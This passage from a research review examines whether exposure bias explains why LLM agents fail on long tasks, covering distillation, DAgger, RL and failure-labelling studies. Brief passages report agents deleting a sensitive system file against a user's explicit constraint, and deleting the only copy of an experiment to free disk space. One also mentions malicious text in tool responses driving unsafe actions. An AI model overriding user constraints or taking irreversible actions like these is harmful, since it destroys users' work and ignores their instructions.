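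Li and colleagues checked whether the mismatch had shrunk by letting the 4B students work on 100 tasks and measuring the KL divergence between student and teacher on the states the student reached. Under imitation, the divergence per token fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to 0.126 as training continued, while under DAgger it stayed near 0.10. Li and colleagues interpret the rise as covariate shift, but a student that overfits a small set of runs would also diverge from its teacher, including on the teacher's states. Measuring the divergence on both the student's and the teacher's states, as Arora and colleagues did for text, would have separated the two explanations.

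They don't break down the gains by task length, but they had Claude Opus 4.7 classify the failures. Edits to the wrong file, the mistake in the tax example, made up 24% of the 4B student's failed patches after imitation and still made up 20% after DAgger.

### Handing over to an expert midway

In *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) first measured how far students drift from their expert. They gave ten coding problems to the expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and to two students already trained to imitate it. At each turn they converted the history into a vector with an embedding model, which places similar texts close together, and compared the students' vectors with the expert's. The distance fell until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept rising steadily. Separate runs of the expert stayed close together.

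This is good evidence that agents reach states unlike those in their training data, even after imitation. It doesn't show that they act worse there, because an embedding also reflects harmless differences in wording or in the order of work.

In the proposed remedy, the student starts a task and the expert takes over at a random turn between 0 and 30. If the final patch passes the tests, the student learns from the expert's turns in that run. In one example, the student failed to find a bug in 29 turns, and the expert then found and fixed it.

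Extra expert data does not easily explain the gains. A 32-billion-parameter student initially solved 31.2% of SWE-bench Verified. Training on 2,000 full demonstrations raised this to 34.4%, and training on 3,000 raised it to 36.0%. A mix of 961 demonstrations and 961 corrected runs raised it to 39.0%, even though it contained fewer runs than either set of demonstrations and the expert had written only part of each corrected run. In early experiments, such a mix also did better than corrected runs alone, so states the expert reached were still useful for training.

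The gain depended on what else the student learned from these runs. The best model, which had more demonstrations in its mix, reached 40.0%. When the student also learned from its own turns in the same successful runs, the score dropped to 31.8%, almost back to where it had started. Leaving in repetitive runs, in which an agent had repeated an identical action or read files 20 times in a row, lowered the score to 36.4%, even though these were fewer than 4% of the total. So training on the student's own states isn't enough unless the student also has something better than its own behaviour to learn from in those states.

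Lauffer and colleagues compared early handovers with late ones, though not short tasks with long ones. Training on runs with a handover in turns 0–6 gave a score of 31.0%, compared with 32.4% for turns 7–15 and 32.6% for turns 16–30. We would expect this order from exposure bias, but the highest and lowest scores differ by only eight tasks out of 500, which could easily be chance.

### Separating the states from the learning signal

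In on-policy distillation, the student works alone, and the teacher then assigns a probability to each token the student wrote. In the usual version, the training signal for a token is

signal = ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability)

If the student gives a token a probability of 60% and the teacher gives it 15%, the signal is ln(0.15/0.60), or about −1.4, and training makes that token less likely.

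On-policy distillation differs from imitation in both the states it trains on and the loss it uses. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (Zhao, Xin and colleagues, 2026) varied the two separately on maths problems, with a student of 0.6 billion parameters. Switching from the teacher's prefixes to the student's raised accuracy by 1.8 points on average. Switching from the type of loss used in imitation to the type used in on-policy distillation raised it by 2.5 points. Comparing imitation with on-policy distillation can therefore make exposure bias look more important than it is.

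When training covered only the first 128 tokens of each answer, using the student's own prefixes made almost no difference (the published averages imply a gain of about 0.05 points). With 4,096 tokens, it added 3.6 points, while changing the loss added only 1.2. This is one of the few direct signs that training on a model's own states helps more as length grows, although the task was to write a single answer. The student's own prefixes also take more compute, because the student has to keep writing new ones, while it can reuse the teacher's. In the 128-token setting, the teacher's prefixes gave better results for the same compute.

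For agents, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Collect for Coverage, Replay with Evidence*, made a similar comparison on coding tasks. In one condition, the student worked through whole tasks and trained on a random turn. In another, it received a stored history written by the teacher, wrote only the next turn, and trained on that turn with the same kind of signal. The main difference is who produced the history. These are the success rates on SWE-bench Verified for students from two model families:

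| Training | Qwen3.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2% | 10.8% |
| Plain imitation | 54.7% | 17.6% |
| Distillation on the teacher's histories | 53.7% | 17.1% |
| Distillation on the student's histories | 57.7% | 20.3% |
| The teacher itself | 67.2% | 43.0% |

Training students on their own histories raised scores by 4.0 and 3.2 points. Hou and colleagues trained each student three times, and scores varied by about a point or less between runs, so the gain is probably real. On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of difficult web research questions, the difference was only 1.2 points, which is within the noise. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the student reused stored histories but produced new ones throughout when it worked alone. Even with their own histories, the students scored 10 and 23 points below their teachers.

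### When the teacher gives bad advice

On-policy distillation has a converse problem, because the teacher has to judge what should follow a prefix it would never have written, and may judge this badly. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking When It Strays*, call this "reversed exposure bias". They found that the teacher made different predictions after the student's text than after the teacher's own, and that the difference grew with length. But even a perfect teacher would predict different words after different texts, so this doesn't show that the teacher's predictions get worse.

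Tests of accuracy are more convincing. In *O²PD* (2026), a teacher that scored 85.8% on maths problems completed solutions that a student had begun, and its accuracy fell as the student's part grew longer. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because accuracy has to equal the student's own 73.8% when the student writes the whole solution. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) found a marked decline on incorrect student attempts. The teacher may even copy the student's faults. In *Mismatch Matters* (2026), a teacher that took over after a student had started to repeat itself continued the loop in 93% of cases. This could be one reason Lauffer and colleagues had to filter out repetitive runs even though the student learned only from the expert's turns.

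Teachers also seem to teach better after training on students' partial solutions. *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) first used reinforcement learning to train a teacher to complete solutions begun by a student. Students then learned more from this teacher than from one given the same amount of training on whole problems.

Wang and colleagues' method, MOTAB, backtracks to a point where the teacher can still help. The teacher scores each reasoning step as the student writes it. If a score falls too low, the software finds the step where the scores dropped most sharply, and the teacher writes a correction from just before that step. The student then trains on its own failed attempt, followed by a word such as "However" and the correction. A 4B student trained this way solved 34% of the AIME 2024 competition problems on the first attempt, compared with 21% after plain imitation and 31% without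 the backtracking. In a separate comparison with smaller models, though, MOTAB scored 34% and a form of on-policy distillation scored 33%, on a set of only 30 problems. Bad advice from the teacher may not hurt on-policy distillation very much on maths problems like these.

*SAGE-OPD* (2026) points out that the harm could be greater for agents, because their early mistakes also change the environment. In Hou and colleagues' method, the student begins some runs and the teacher completes them. The method also discards the updates on which the teacher is least certain and selects turns that later events showed to be important. The Qwen3.5 student reached 59.5% with this method, compared with 57.7% when distilled entirely on its own histories, and the method needed 44% fewer actions in the environment. A student's own states are therefore not always the best ones to train on, although the method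 combines several changes and these scores don't show how much each contributed.

### Real mistakes and planted ones

The retrieval study by Qiu and colleagues comes much closer to an adequate test of exposure bias. It kept the number of training states the same and took the correct answers from the dataset instead of a teacher, so extra data from a teacher could not explain the gain. Training took 60 minutes instead of 37, mostly because the retriever had to collect its own states, but the schedule of training updates was the same.

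Training the agent on its own states changed the share of successful searches by one or two percentage points at the first two steps. It raised the share from 28% to 39% at the third step and from 15% to 23% at the fourth. These gains came mainly from the better recovery described earlier. On identical states, success rose from 67% to 69% after a clean history, from 25% to 36% after one wrong passage, and from 15% to 29% after two or more. If the agent's skill had improved in general, success should also have risen clearly after clean histories.

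The comparison by task length is less clear. The share of questions for which the retriever found every required passage rose by 6.2 points for questions that needed two passages and by 7.6 points for those that needed three. With four, both retrievers failed on more than 90% of questions, which left little room for a difference. On two harder test sets, with questions that needed three to eight passages, the gains were 5.7 and 10.4 points.

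Planted mistakes turned out to be almost as useful as real ones. These are the shares of questions with every passage found, by what made up half of the training states (the other half had correct histories throughout):

| Half of the training states | Complete answers |
|---|---|
| Correct histories | 44.6% |
| Correct histories with planted errors | 47.9% |
| Own states, collected once | 48.4% |
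| Own states, collected again in every round | 50.5% |

Training on the model's own states had a clear advantage only when Qiu and colleagues kept collecting new ones as the retriever improved. That advantage may be smaller than it looks, because each figure comes from a single training run, and the last method averaged 49.3% over five other runs. If agents behave similarly, developers could get a good part of the benefit by adding errors to existing demonstrations, as long as they can supply a correct next action. Adding errors is harder for an agent, because each one has to appear in the files as well as in the history.

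### Removing the mistakes instead

Xu, Chen and Li (2026) found in *CLEANER* that removing a model's own mistakes from its training helped, whereas it should do harm if practice with those mistakes is so valuable. They used reinforcement learning to train small models that write and run Python code to solve problems. Whenever the code crashed, the model had up to three chances to repair it. If it succeeded, the software replaced the failed attempt with the working code, and the model trained on a history in which it seemed to have written correct code straight away.

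After training with this replacement, the 4B model solved 72.1% of AIME 2024 problems and 64.6% of AIME 2025 problems when tested without it. After the same reinforcement learning with the errors left in, it solved 66.7% and 59.4%. The repairs required extra compute, and the size of the gain depended on the settings. At half the learning rate, the gain fell to 3.9 points on the 2024 problems and 0.9 on the 2025 problems.

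Xu and colleagues argue that rewarding a successful run reinforces every action in it, including the code that crashed. This fits Lauffer and colleagues' finding that a student can get worse by learning from its own turns in successful runs. Removing errors from the history may teach the model to make fewer mistakes, and on short problems that could help more than practice at recovering from them. But Xu and colleagues left the errors in 30% of the 7B model's runs to preserve its ability to debug. A crash is also one of the mildest mistakes an agent can make, because it produces an error message and usually leaves nothing to undo, while an agent that edits the wrong tax.py gets no such warning.

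### Why reinforcement learning may not be enough

Reinforcement learning removes the mismatch only for the tasks a model practises. Even on those tasks, the model has to find out what to do in the states it reaches, and on long tasks the reward may give it very little information. Li and colleagues' student models gained only about half a point from reinforcement learning. The training used GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task, in this case eight. If all eight fail, none is better than the others, so the model learns nothing from the task. An agent that succeeds in 10% of its attempts will fail all eight 43% of the time.

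Learning from one reward per attempt gets much harder as tasks get longer. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right and can't recover from errors completes a 460-step task about 1% of the time. At that rate, 92% of groups of eight attempts contain no success. Even when an attempt succeeds, training has only one reward for hundreds of actions, most of which may have made no difference. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) argues that the resulting noise can grow exponentially with the number of steps. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) is more cautious, noting that the noise also depends on other things, such as the baseline that training compares rewards with.

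Reinforcement learning can work very well when the model is strong enough to succeed fairly often. In *T1* (2026), imitation improved a 122-billion-parameter model by 5.6 points on tasks in a computer terminal, and reinforcement learning added another 14.6. This is weak evidence for exposure bias, because reinforcement learning changed both the learning signal and the states the model trained on. *T1* cautions that success on its main benchmark doesn't establish how well a model will do on longer tasks.

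Some of the states a model reaches on its own remain rare however it is trained. If a model makes a certain mistake in one run out of 1,000, it will make it about twice in 2,000 training runs, but about 1,000 times in a million runs after deployment. Successful training makes this worse, because a model that makes a mistake less often also gets less practice at repairing it.

Agents also often train on shorter runs than they face in use. *KLong* (2026) trained its agent with time limits that it raised in stages, because some tasks take more than 12 hours and reinforcement learning on complete tasks was infeasible. *LexiHorizon* (2026) describes search agents that run out of context before they can answer and so never receive a reward. *Long-MDR* (2026) starts with short runs because an agent that can't yet search well mostly wastes the additional steps. Longer runs don't always improve training.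 In *Elastic Horizon* (2026), a limit of 50 turns helped on AppWorld but made training unstable on BFCL, a benchmark of function calls.

Longer demonstrations have a similar drawback in imitation learning. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) found that longer demonstrations made agents more persistent, which helped on tasks that required recovery. But the agent trained on the longest demonstrations solved one easy task in only three of eight attempts, while an agent trained on demonstrations half as long solved it in five. On another easy task, the first agent often wrote a working script, noticed a small formatting problem and broke the script while trying to fix it.

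Skill on short tasks doesn't automatically carry over to long ones. *h1* (2025) joined school maths problems into chains and trained models on increasingly long chains with reinforcement learning. It found that success on a chain depended on more than accuracy on single problems, and that this training improved both. The other skills needed could include coping with an agent's own earlier answers, but they could also include keeping track of intermediate results, which an agent would need even if it never made a mistake.

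Researchers could test for exposure bias after reinforcement learning by training an agent on runs of at most 100 steps and then measuring its hazard rate on much longer tasks. A sharp rise soon after step 100 would suggest that the agent struggles in states it never practised. The rise could also occur because the later work is harder, so researchers could check whether a second agent, trained on longer runs, fails as often when it continues from the same states.

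## What other causes do agent benchmarks point to?

Researchers who sort failed runs by cause most often blame bad planning. They also find that agents lose track of information, hold false beliefs about their environment, guess before they know enough and can't tell good work from bad. All of these problems can occur without exposure bias, but it can also cause some of them, because an agent that has never practised in the states its own actions lead to may plan badly there or fail to check its beliefs.

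### Longer versions of easy tasks

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, built a benchmark called HORIZON by lengthening tasks that agents could already do. They measure a task's length by the fewest actions needed to finish it. Buying wireless headphones for under $200, for example, takes eight. They lengthened operating-system and database tasks by adding required steps, such as permission checks. For websites and a pair of simulated robot arms, they joined separate tasks into one. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 failed 1,995 of 3,132 attempts.

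Success dropped sharply beyond a certain task length, which differed between domains. On websites it collapsed when tasks were made only slightly longer, while on operating-system and database tasks it held up through larger increases. With the robot arms, the GPT model's success rate fell from 93% on the shortest tasks to 41%, 26% and 7% as the tasks grew. These figures are rough, but the first drop is far too steep to result from errors compounding at a constant rate. At a constant rate, success would fall to 41% only on tasks almost twelve times as long as the shortest ones, and the extensions were much smaller than that.

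Exposure bias can't explain much of this drop either, because the model wrote its whole plan before the arms moved. It had to continue its own text, but it never had to respond to the results of its actions. More likely, the model did worse because planning for several goals is harder than planning for one. In one run, the plan called for an arm to pick up a second cube while it was still holding the first.

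Wang and colleagues then had a language model read the failed runs and label each with one of seven causes: trouble with the environment, misread instructions, planning errors, false assumptions, memory limits, forgotten constraints, and "history error accumulation", in which early mistakes persist and distort later work. They checked the labels on 40 runs using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.61 between two human annotators and 0.84 between the model and one human.

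| Domain | Failed runs | Planning errors | Other common labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | 582 | 74.9% | environment 11.3%, memory limits 6.2% |
| Operating systems | 1,282 | 36.7% | instructions 25.9%, environment 17.3%, memory limits 15.1% |
| Databases | 53 | 79.3% | false assumptions 7.5% |
| Robot arms | 78 | 94.9% | – |

History error accumulation, the label closest to exposure bias, accounts for 0.1% of the operating-system failures, or about one run. It doesn't appear in the other domains.

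How strongly this counts against exposure bias depends on how the failures were labeled. In their published examples, Wang and colleagues chose the nearest cause at the point where the run went wrong. By that rule, an agent that edits the wrong tax.py and later ruins the configuration while trying to make the tests pass has made a planning error, even if it would never have touched the configuration without the first mistake. That planning error could well be exposure bias, since the expert never had to plan from a state where things had already gone wrong. A planning error at the very start of a task can't be, and training on the agent's own states would help with it only by making the agent a better planner.

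Wang and colleagues also conclude that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer. Their published figures break down the failure labels by domain and by model but not by task length, so they don't show this shift. The figures also don't support calling forgotten constraints a dominant bottleneck, because forgotten constraints can account for at most about 6% of failures once the other labels are counted.

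### Reading causes off a finished log

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) raise a more basic objection to this method in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. They argue that nobody can tell from a finished log whether something caused a failure or merely accompanied it. They cite a study of failures in multi-agent systems, which found that poor verification was also frequent in successful runs. If agents skip tests about as often when they succeed as when they fail, skipped tests explain little, however often a judge finds them in failed runs.

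The shares can also reflect what a benchmark contains. Pakhomov and Nijkamp looked at an agent-safety benchmark in which responses from outside services carried the malicious text behind 85% of unsafe actions. Such responses also carried the malicious text in 85% of the tasks, so their share of unsafe actions doesn't single them out as the main danger. Nearly two thirds of HORIZON's failures come from operating-system tasks, so a different mix of domains would have produced a different ranking of causes.

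Language models are also poor at finding where a run went wrong. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people mark the first mistake in real runs on software, computer-use and science tasks, then asked six leading models to find it. The best model found it in 27% of the software runs and 32% of the computer-use runs. When two models sorted the mistakes people had marked, their agreement (kappa) was 0.66 for ten broad families but only 0.30 for detailed categories.

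Rahman and colleagues also reached a very different answer from HORIZON about accumulated errors, largely because the two studies addressed different questions. Rahman's judges decided whether each mistake was new or followed from an earlier one. The share of mistakes that followed from earlier ones rose from 42% in the first third of a run to 61% in the last third. In HORIZON, the influence of earlier mistakes appears in almost no failures.

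The human labels show that mistakes cluster. In software tasks, 3% of steps after a correct step were wrong, compared with 40% of steps after a wrong one. In computer-use tasks, the figures were 5% and 58%. Mistakes were therefore more than ten times as common after a wrong step, but differences between tasks could produce this gap even if no mistake affected later steps. Suppose agents get 44% of steps wrong on a tenth of tasks and 0.4% wrong on the rest, and no step affects the next. A wrong step will then follow a correct one 3% of the time and another wrong one 41% of the time, close to the software figures. Real tasks are unlikely to divide so neatly, but we can't tell from the clustering alone how much one mistake raises the chance of another.

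In about 43% of the failed runs, failure built up gradually, with no single turning point. This fits poorly with the idea that one mistake leads the agent into unfamiliar states. Exposure bias could still play a part if many small differences moved the agent away from the expert's states.

### The test that would settle it

Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to support claims about an agent's history with frozen-state experiments. In these experiments, the agent continues from a saved state with a changed history. They list four ways to change the history: repair a mistake, attribute the same words to someone else, substitute neutral text of equal length, or insert a mistake that never happened. Earlier sections described experiments of all four kinds.

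They also require researchers to measure whether the restored state behaves like the original. None of the earlier experiments they reviewed reports doing this. To test whether it matters, they saved 24 states in AgentCE-Bench, the grid-filling benchmark from the history-cleaning study, set the agent's tools to fail at random, and let a fixed script continue from each state. Copies restored from the same snapshot behaved identically to one another in all 24 cases. But they behaved differently from the original run in 9 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 cases when tools failed 20% of the time.

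The snapshots didn't save the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which calls failed, so every copy restarted the sequence from the same wrong place. A researcher who compared the copies only with one another would have missed the error. Saving the position removed all the differences.

This fault need not ruin an experiment. The final scores were the same in every case because the script retried each failed call until it worked. A researcher who averages over many continuations also doesn't need the same tool calls to fail each time, as long as calls fail equally often. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found a second, more worrying fault on AppWorld. Copying the old database files back had no effect until they also reset the versions held in memory, and no error message appeared. A researcher who missed this could think an agent's change was gone when it wasn't, and would then attribute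 the effect of the changed environment to the history.

### Losing information in a long context

As a run gets longer, the agent can lose information in two ways. The text may exceed the model's limit, so the software cuts or condenses it, or the text may still be there but the model fails to use it. HORIZON calls the first "memory limitation". This label applied to 25% of GPT-5-mini's failures on operating-system tasks but only 2% of Claude Sonnet 4's failures across all domains, so its share of failures depends heavily on the model.

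Controlled experiments give better evidence that performance declines with length. In the running-total task and in ALFWorld, models did worse after longer histories that contained no mistakes, so the extra text or its unusual form must have caused the decline.

Results from ordinary benchmarks are harder to interpret. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a benchmark of conversations that require tools, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on the first request, 65.4% on the first follow-up and 68.6% on the second. *ToolTurns* warns that its judge had no access to tool results from earlier requests and may have misjudged answers that relied on them. The scores also don't look like a steady decline with length, since they rose between the first and second follow-ups.

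If an expert's history harms the agent's performance as much as the agent's own history of the same length, the cause isn't exposure bias. No training can bring back text that has left the context, although an agent can learn to take notes before that happens. When the text is still in the context, practice on long runs should help, and long demonstrations might provide that practice just as well as the agent's own attempts. The effect of length overlaps somewhat with exposure bias, though, because a weak agent takes unnecessary steps. An expert may need 40 steps where the agent needs 150, so an agent trained only on the expert's runs has to work at a length it has never practised.

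### Forgetting what the user ruled out

An agent can easily overlook a constraint that the user stated once at the start, hundreds of commands earlier. In one of HORIZON's examples, an agent was told not to modify sensitive system files and later ran a script that deleted one, even though the instruction was still in its context.

Training on the agent's own states would not necessarily fix this, because most rewards depend only on the result. If the tests pass, an agent that ignored the constraint gets the same reward as one that respected it, so reinforcement learning could even strengthen the habit. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their runs. None were necessary for the task, and three quarters were irreversible. In one run that counted as a success, the agent ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long experiment.

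Exposure bias could contribute here too. An expert who monitors disk space never has to decide in a hurry what to delete, so the demonstrations contain no example of that decision. The agent faces it late in a long run, long after it was given the constraint. To separate exposure bias from forgetting, a test would have to repeat the constraint just before the decision. If the agent then respects it, forgetting was probably the cause.

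### Believing something false about the environment

An agent has to infer the state of its files or web pages from the output it sees, and its inferences can diverge from the actual state. In one HORIZON run, an agent listed the files in a folder but sent the list to a text file, so the command printed nothing. The agent concluded that the folder was empty and answered "0".

On operating-system tasks, 44% of Claude Sonnet 4's failures fell under labels for trouble with the environment, which include failing to notice its state. In the history-cleaning study, a log that falsely reported success lowered agents' scores by about 17 points. This differs from the text-file case, in which the agent misled itself.

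Feedback makes a large difference to whether a false belief lasts. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, software agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved 72% of the tasks in which they made one. Computer-use agents usually noticed their first mistake but solved only 19% of such tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute this gap to feedback, because failing tests and error messages reveal mistakes in code and passing tests confirm the repair, while the computer-use tasks offered less such feedback. The tasks may also have differed in difficulty, so feedback might not account for the whole gap.

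An agent will have false beliefs when the environment hides its state, however it was trained. But in the case of the blank screen, the agent could have seen the contents of the text file by running one more command. Of all the rival causes, unchecked beliefs like this one are the most likely to be a result of exposure bias. An expert usually knows what a command has done, so recordings of expert work contain few moments of doubt. A model that copies them learns to move on after each command. Training on its own runs would show it cases where moving on was a mistake.

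### Guessing before the request is complete

Models also do worse when they receive a request piece by piece. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi et al., 2025) compared how 15 models performed when they received the same information in one prompt or over several turns. Across six kinds of task, performance was 39% lower on average when the information was spread out. Models answered too early, filled the gaps with assumptions and then relied on them after the user had supplied the missing facts. An agent can end up in the same position after a single clear request, because it discovers many of the requirements as it works. The tax agent, for example, chose a file before it had found out which one the program loads.

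Newer models still do worse when a request comes in pieces. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with five models, scoring them from 0 to 1. Scores fell by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5 and 0.224 for the much smaller Qwen3-14B. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) used questions that required several facts and found that GPT-5.6 Luna still lost an average of 5.4 points out of 100, even with a search system.

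Li and colleagues then tested whether the models' own earlier replies lowered their scores. They kept the user's messages, replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577, a gain of about a seventh of the average loss from receiving the request in pieces. Repeating "Acknowledged" to match the length of the original replies worked equally well, so the gain didn't come from a shorter history.

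The average change was small because large gains on some tasks offset large losses on others. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that required calling software functions and fell by 0.133 on programming tasks, perhaps because the removed drafts contained useful code. Replacing all the model's earlier replies with the same word also creates an unfamiliar conversation, and the model still has to combine the information from separate messages.

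Training gives a different impression of how much a model's own replies matter. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, worked with models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on school maths problems. Llama-3.1-8B solved 71.5% of the problems when all the pieces were in one prompt and 44.7% when they arrived one at a time. The researchers first fine-tuned it on examples of waiting and asking for the missing facts. They then trained it to give the same final answers in a conversation as it gave to a single prompt:

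| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | Problems solved in pieces |
|---|---|
| None | 44.7% |
| Examples of waiting and asking | 55.6% |
| The same, then matching its single-prompt answers after prewritten replies | 60.0% |
| The same, then matching its single-prompt answers after its own replies | 71.7% |

The last two rows use the same kind of learning signal and differ mainly in who wrote the earlier replies, so the 11.7-point gap between them is good evidence of exposure bias, at least for a small model on short conversations. But the examples of waiting, which other models had worded, contributed almost as much. They taught the model not to guess, rather than how to cope with its own guesses.

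So training a model on its own replies removes part of this problem. But the problem would probably remain if reinforcement learning rewarded each reply separately, because that favours answering immediately over asking a question. Chen and colleagues suspect that ordinary post-training created the habit of answering immediately in this way. A model can therefore train extensively in states its own replies led to and still learn the wrong behaviour.

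### Misjudging one's own work

An agent also has to decide when its work is good enough to build on or hand in. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do themselves. An earlier report on the project, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), lists graphic design and planning research projects as examples. On every task, all six models fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more, although the two are about level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

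In the research tasks, models tended to settle for their first attempt and had trouble telling which findings mattered. They also preferred their own output to better human work. Hong's study didn't vary task length, so it doesn't show whether poor judgement does more harm on longer tasks. It plausibly does, because an agent has to accept or reject more intermediate results along the way.

Rahman and colleagues found signs of the same weakness in longer runs. When nothing in the environment indicated a mistake, agents noticed it in only about one run in seven. In 84% of failed software and computer-use runs, the last step looked correct on its own. To see how much better judgement could help, the researchers trained a small model, Scout, to check each step. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks in a computer terminal, agents succeeded in 81.8% of single attempts, and in 90.2% of tasks when Scout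 chose among several attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, the gain was only 2.4 percentage points. Scout didn't change how the agents worked, so these gains came entirely from recognising the better attempts. Because a good judge would help whatever the cause of failure, we can't infer from these gains why the other attempts failed.

A model that favors its own output seems to accept what it wrote too readily, which is almost the opposite of what the usual account of exposure bias would suggest. Still, a model that has only imitated experts has had little practice rejecting its own work. Recordings of experts also usually end when the expert has produced something good, so the model may learn to treat work as finished after a certain amount of activity, whatever its quality.

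Training an agent on its own attempts could correct this if someone graded them well. Good grading is feasible for code with thorough tests, but much harder for a research plan, because a program can't check it and a model judging it may favor the same kinds of plans as the agent.
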